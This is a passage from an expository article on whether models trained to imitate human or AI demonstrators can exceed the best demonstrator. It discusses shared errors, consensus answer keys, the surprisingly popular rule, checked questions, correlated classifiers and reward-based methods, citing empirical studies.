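In the earlier example, the guesses were 90, 100 and 130, and the true value was 105. If everyone moves halfway toward the group's average, the guesses become about 98, 103 and 118. The average is still about 107, so it is as accurate as before. But the best individual guess has improved from 100 to about 103, which is just as close to the true value, so the average no longer beats it. If everyone instead moves halfway toward a confident person who guessed 130, the guesses become 110, 115 and 130. Their average is about 118, and its squared error rises from 3 to 178.

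Most text comes from people who have read other people's text, so both kinds of influence probably affect what language models learn. The first kind would make the authors better and leave an imitator less room to beat them. The second would repeat a prominent author's mistake many times in the training data.

Working together can also help, since discussion can spread knowledge as well as errors. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) applied contribution weights to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The method worked better when forecasters had trained in probabilistic reasoning or worked in teams.

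#### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Some questions mislead most people even if those people never communicate. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, by Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), football fans bet more than $20,000 against point spreads over a season. A point spread is the margin by which the favorite must win for a bet on it to pay off. The spreads put the favorites at a disadvantage, yet the fans picked favorites more often than underdogs, even when they knew the spreads were unfair. The bias grew as the season went on.

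When fans instead estimated the margin of victory, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. They had the relevant knowledge but answered differently when asked to bet. A model trained on their bets would learn the bias, and lowering its temperature would make it pick favorites even more often. If it were trained on their estimates instead, it could compare each predicted margin with the spread and avoid the mistake. What an imitator can learn from a group therefore depends on which questions the group answered as well as on what its members know.

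### A small crowd and a very large one

Adding people to a group can make its majority vote less accurate, because people share some errors. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, use mathematics and simulations to show that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate across a realistic mix of easy and hard tasks. For example, if each person is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, and their errors are otherwise independent, one person is right 65% of the time overall. A majority vote of five people is right about 69% of the time, but accuracy falls toward 50% as the group grows much larger.

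| Voters | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A few voters can correct most mistakes on the easy questions. Adding more mainly makes the group more likely to get the hard questions wrong.

An imitator at zero temperature behaves like the unlimited crowd. A user can imitate the smaller group instead by drawing five answers at a temperature of 1 and taking the most common one. If the imitation is perfect, this is the same as asking five people chosen at random. This method is less accurate on easy questions but gets some of the hard ones right. The best number of draws depends on how many questions mislead most people, which the user can't learn from the answers alone.

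### When the answer key is itself a consensus

Any comparison between a group and its best member needs an answer key, which is often just what a panel of experts agreed on. This can make an imitator look better than any human. Suppose most graders misread the same 10% of images and, as a group, get the rest right. One exceptional grader reads those images correctly but misreads a different 5%. A model that always gives the majority's answer is right on 90% of the images, and the exceptional grader on 95%. If the majority's grades serve as the answer key, the model scores 100% and the exceptional grader 85%.

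In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease. They then reviewed together every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus. Judged against the consensus grades, each specialist alone had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the moderate or worse cases. The majority vote of their original grades had detected 88.1%, more than the best specialist, but had still missed 11.9%. If the majority vote had been the answer key, anyone who correctly detected the missed cases would have been marked as raising false alarms.

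On the full five-point scale, the majority did not clearly beat the best specialist. Krause and colleagues measured agreement with the final grades using weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones and equals 1 when two sets of grades are identical. The individual specialists scored between 0.82 and 0.91, and their majority scored 0.91.

Three general ophthalmologists also graded the images, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade on 193 images. The most common cause, in 36% of these cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. The same dust spot can appear in many photographs and mislead several graders, so their errors share a cause. Discussion was critical to correcting these errors.

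A poor answer key can also hide progress. The researchers trained neural networks on photographs at different resolutions and measured how well each network separated healthy eyes from those with at least mild disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Against the adjudicated grades, higher resolution raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984. Against the majority's grades, the gain was only about 0.01. Sharper images presumably helped the network see small signs of disease that the majority had missed, and these correct detections counted as mistakes when scored against the majority's grades.

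Adjudication doesn't guarantee the truth either, since all three specialists could miss the same thing. They also discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so an error all three made at the start would have stayed in the answer key. Physical evidence is better where it exists. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that dermatologists also did poorly on skin images that were difficult for neural networks. Tissue samples had confirmed the labels of 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels the researchers could trace, so the networks and the dermatologists really were making errors on the same images. An answer key based on the dermatologists' consensus would have concealed many of those errors.

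Krause and colleagues came close to testing imitation directly. They trained their final network on human grades of more than 1.6 million images, but used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose its settings. Its weighted kappa was 0.84.

| Grader | Weighted kappa against the adjudicated grades |
|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 0.87 |
| Individual retina specialists | 0.82 to 0.91 |
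| Network | 0.84 |

The network matched the best ophthalmologist but not the ophthalmologists' majority or the best specialist. The comparison favors the specialists because they helped decide the final grades. It also disadvantages the network, which the researchers had set to err on the side of reporting disease. The researchers didn't score the individual graders the network had learned from, so the study doesn't show whether the network beat the best of them.

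## Information that can expose a shared error

Suppose every demonstrator believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In one possible world, $W_1$, they are right. In another, $W_2$, the capital is Harrisburg and they are all wrong. If they write the same things in both worlds, a learner that sees only their writing gets the same data $D$ either way, and Bayes' rule leaves its opinion where it started:

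$$\frac{P(W_1|D)}{P(W_2|D)} \;=\; \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}\times\frac{P(D|W_1)}{P(D|W_2)} \;=\; \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}.$$

More text or a larger network won't help, because the two worlds will still predict the data equally well. The copying pair, whose answers looked exactly like those of two perfect people, was a milder case of the same problem. The learner can still use a prior preference, such as one for simple rules, but the experiment with consistent errors gave little reason to rely on that.

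The argument applies only to errors that nothing else in the data contradicts. Reporters who cover the Pennsylvania legislature file their stories from Harrisburg whatever the public believes about the state capital, and a model could use that to detect a shared error. When the rest of the text also fits the error, the learner needs another kind of data, one that would differ depending on whether the shared belief is true.

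### Predictions about other people

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) prove in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that people's votes and stated confidence are not enough to guarantee finding the correct answer, even with unlimited respondents who all reason perfectly. Their example compares the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

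In their model, respondents start with odds of 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital. They know that 95% of people would say yes if it were the capital and 67% would if it weren't. For Columbia, the starting odds are 1 to 2, and the two shares are 67% and 17%. Each person sees one private piece of evidence, votes accordingly and updates by Bayes' rule.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
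| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the predictions differ. Prelec and colleagues therefore propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Yes gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more for Columbia, so the rule gives the correct answer to both questions.

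The proof for two possible answers is short. Let $v_1$ be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and $v_0$ the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. Votes follow evidence, so $v_1$ is larger than $v_0$. A person who gives the actual world a probability of $q$ expects the correct answer to get a share of

$$q\,v_1+(1-q)\,v_0,$$

which is below $v_1$ unless that person is certain. Nobody overestimates the vote for the correct answer and some people underestimate it, so the average prediction is too low.

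The rule can recover a correct answer that only a minority knows, but it works only if at least a few people have better evidence. If everyone would vote yes whether the true answer is yes or no, everyone also predicts a unanimous yes. The votes then match the predictions, so the rule can't correct the shared error.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia, where people mostly predicted near-even splits, which gave the rule little information.

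Most people assume that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, because expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared assumption once per voter. In the art study, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to call a work expensive. It distinguished cheap works from expensive ones about as well as the best individuals did, but did not clearly beat them.

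Later tests on forecasts found smaller benefits. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies and compares the results with forecasts from the statistics site FiveThirtyEight.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
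| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US elections | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 US elections | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among knowledgeable forecasters, the rule gained between 2.5 and 6.5 correct predictions per study (a tie counts as half), which could be due to chance. A weaker result is unsurprising, since no minority of forecasters knows in advance who will win a game. An earlier study, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reported that the rule beat every alternative among self-rated experts, but Rutchick and colleagues say the rule lost to the majority vote in that study.

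Predictions about others can also help identify individual experts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses them to weight probability forecasts. This method outperformed the others tested on 500 yes-or-no problems.

#### Predictions from language models and in ordinary text

An imitator could apply the rule without a survey. Its probability of answering yes estimates the actual vote, and its answer when asked what percentage of people would say yes estimates the predicted vote. Both numbers come from predicting what people write, so the method is still imitation except for the choice between the answers.

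Tests with language models are discouraging so far. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for 25 answers to each question and for predictions of how other models would vote. None of the five ways they tried to combine the answers, including the surprisingly popular rule, was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models were much better at predicting the vote than at judging whether their own answers were right. All five models had training beyond imitation. The tests also had only 35 to 100 questions each, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

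According to the paper's main text, the *opposite* of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on the 35 hardest questions, but according to its appendix, the surprisingly popular answer itself did well on them. Even if the 80% figure is correct, it would not mean much, because reversing a plain vote would have scored about as well. Each model's majority answer was right less than 30% of the time on these yes-or-no questions.

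Ai and colleagues calculate predictions from past answers instead of asking for them. For example, they use how often one model answers yes when another answers no. They prove that when errors are independent, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under a majority vote. Predictions calculated this way add no information to the answers, so they can't distinguish between two worlds in which the answers are the same.

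Ordinary text contains some predictions about what other people believe. People who correct a myth often mention that most people believe it, while people who repeat the myth rarely mention the correction. A model could learn to treat that asymmetry as a sign of who knows more. It is an open question whether such remarks are common and accurate enough for this to work.

Conspiracy theories show how the signal could mislead. Suppose 5% of people believe one and think that 10% of people do, while everyone else thinks that 2% do. The average prediction is 2.4%, less than the actual 5%, so the theory is surprisingly popular. Real people might misjudge one another in this way, although ideal reasoners would not.

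### Answers that someone has checked

A few questions with known answers let us measure a source's reliability directly, without assuming that sources err independently. For example, if a source is right either 90% or 70% of the time, we can accept it if it gets enough of these questions right.

| Checked questions | Correct answers needed | Chance that a 90% source fails | Chance that a 70% source passes |
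|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 30 | 25 | 7% | 8% |
| 50 | 41 | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 82 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

About 30 checks are enough to expose the copying pair fairly reliably, and 50 are enough to do so with good reliability. Distinguishing a 90% accurate source from an 87% accurate one as reliably as the 30 checks do here takes about 900 checks. For the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested on Colombian law, a few dozen checks would have identified the weakest models but might not have identified the best one.

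Crowdsourcing companies already mix questions with known answers into their workers' tasks. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied how many of these checks to use when workers estimate numbers such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports their rule of thumb as the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 30 checks for 900 labels. A small pool of checks is risky because workers can recognize repeated questions.

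The checks must also resemble the questions that matter. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using between a few tens and a hundred checks whose answers are known with certainty and which follow the same distribution as the other questions. These requirements conflict when the other questions are hard, because questions with certain answers tend to be easy. Suppose two doctors both diagnose 98% of textbook cases correctly, but one gets 90% of difficult cases right and the other 70%. They would score equally on textbook checks, which also wouldn't reveal a misconception that both doctors hold about the difficult cases.

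Knowing exactly how reliable everyone is isn't enough to find a correct answer that nobody gives, unless the question has only two options. In that case, the learner can reverse a crowd that is usually wrong. For example, a season of results would show that the football fans who kept betting on favorites were losing against the point spread, so a learner could bet on the underdogs instead. With four options, a learner that knows the crowd is wrong still has to choose among the other three.

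Checked answers score how well an action worked, and strict imitation excludes that kind of information. A learner that uses 30 checked answers to decide whom to copy still gets nearly all its knowledge from demonstrators, but if it uses them to overrule all the demonstrators, it is no longer imitating on those questions.

### Groups that err together

A learner without any checks can still look for people whose agreement is suspicious. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) extends the Dawid-Skene model by assuming that people belong to groups, each with a hidden "teacher". Members of a group copy their teacher imperfectly, and the teachers make independent errors.

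To see how the groups show up in the data, take the expert who is right 90% of the time and the two copiers who are right 70% of the time, and add an independent fourth person who is right 80% of the time. Call the expert 1, the new person 2 and the copiers 3 and 4. As before, $c_{ij}$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. If all four made independent errors, then

$$c_{12}\,c_{34} \;=\; c_{13}\,c_{24},$$

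because each side would be the product of the same four numbers, $2p_i-1$. Here the left side is $0.48\times1=0.48$ and the right side is $0.32\times0.24\approx0.08$, so some of these people must be making errors together. Once the learner treats the copiers as a single voice, the three-person formula gives the correct accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

But we can't tell from the mismatch which pair is at fault. We would see the same answers if the copiers were always right and the other two people made the same errors as each other. Adding more independent people makes that explanation less plausible, since it requires a larger group with shared errors, but never rules it out. If everyone follows one teacher, the method treats that teacher's answers as the truth. It uses only the demonstrators' answers, so it is still a way of choosing what to imitate. Any advantage it has over Dawid-Skene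 comes from a better assumption about how people err.

When there are many people, Jaffe and colleagues score each pair by adding up such mismatches over every choice of two other people, then group people who have high scores with each other. In simulations with 20 classifiers, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true groups until more than six shared a teacher, and a group that errs together is harder to detect the larger it is.

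They also combined about a hundred programs that look for cancer mutations in DNA. The table shows the average of each method's two error rates, one for missed mutations and one for false alarms.

| Dataset | Best single program | Plain vote | Assuming independence | Modeling groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

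The method that modeled the groups beat the best program on two of the three datasets, though only barely on S1. The researchers also gave the true accuracy of every program to a method that assumes programs err independently, and its error rates were the same as those in the fourth column. On these data, knowing each program's accuracy did not make up for ignoring which programs failed together.

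Another way to find shared habits is to ask questions with no right answer, because agreement on them can't come from knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave language models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. This agreement may partly reflect a harmless habit, such as a preference for one letter, so it doesn't measure how often the models share errors on real questions.

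A learner could use such measurements to choose demonstrators whose errors differ. Liu's panel of four models suggests this could help. On competition mathematics, it picked the right answer almost twice as often as a single model that judged the same candidates. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of voting in mathematics to outside checks that can filter out wrong answers, but Liu's panel had none. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' data suggest another reason, which is that wrong answers to competition problems vary more. On problems from the same competition series, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of all wrong answers, compared with 65% to 87% on a broader mathematics test.

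### Rankings and outcomes

People can often tell which of two attempts went better even if they couldn't do better themselves. T-REX, a method that Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from such rankings. It gives each situation $s$ a reward $r(s)$, adds up the rewards over an attempt $\xi$ to get a total $R(\xi)$, and adjusts the rewards to make the recorded rankings probable under

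$$P(\xi_2 \text{ is better than } \xi_1) \;=\; \frac{e^{R(\xi_2)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)}+e^{R(\xi_2)}}.$$

A reinforcement learner then practices to maximize its total reward, and it can outperform the best demonstration. Suppose a robot's demonstrators finish a task in 60, 50 and 40 seconds, and a judge ranks the faster attempts higher. A penalty for each second explains the ranking, and a robot that minimizes the penalty may finish in 20 seconds. But the ranked attempts can't show whether the robot would drop its load at that speed, because none of them was that fast.

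Rankings expose a shared error only if some attempts contain less of it than others. If every operator always picks up a spoon by the edge, ranking their attempts can't show that the handle is better. If some operators use the handle more often and their attempts rank higher, the learned reward can favor the handle even when most attempts use the edge.

D-REX, a follow-up from the same group, ranks attempts without a judge. It trains an imitator, makes its actions increasingly random, and assumes that the noisier attempts are worse. This can teach the learner that purposeful action beats random action, but it backfires when all the demonstrators share an error. Noise also makes the shared habit rarer, so gripping the edge would look like a sign of quality.

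Both methods stop being imitation when the learner begins to practice for a reward. T-REX has already gone beyond imitation by then, because it uses a judgment of how well each attempt went. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a program that uses the environment's own reward instead. The program watches an expert but also learns from its own attempts, and it relies less on the expert when its own experience looks more useful. It scored up to 130% higher than a standard reinforcement learner with no expert to watch, but that figure is not a comparison with the expert.

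A demonstrator can also perform poorly because of the equipment. For example, a joystick may move a three-dimensional robot arm only in a flat plane. Li, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, used demonstrations of this kind to estimate how much progress each situation represents, then let the robot explore shorter routes. A real arm finished its task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than one trained by plain imitation. The equipment limited all the demonstrators, but they understood the goal, so their recordings still showed correctly what counted as progress. That might not be true if they had all held the same false belief about the task.

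In programming, automatic tests can supply the outcomes. Kim (2026), in *Compete then Collaborate*, collected solutions from three commercial AI systems and trained a smaller coding model in two ways. In one, the model imitated the solutions, and in the other, it attempted the same problems and was rewarded for passing the tests.

| Training | Competition problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 (5.9%) |
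| Imitation of the pooled solutions | 2 (2.9%) |
| Reward for passing tests, 200 steps | 5 (7.4%) |
| Reward for passing tests, best point of a 1,000-step run | 6 (8.8%) |

These differences are only one or two problems each, so they are very weak evidence that the reward helped. The evidence that imitation did harm is slightly stronger, because students trained on any one teacher's solutions also did worse on an easier test, at both model sizes Kim tried. Even the best student remained far behind its teachers, which solved 50% to 69% of a separate set of competition problems, so the study does not show a student exceeding a demonstrator.

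It also doesn't test whether outcomes correct errors that the teachers share. Before the student imitated any solutions, Kim removed every one that failed the tests, so a mistake that all three teachers made never reached the imitation data.
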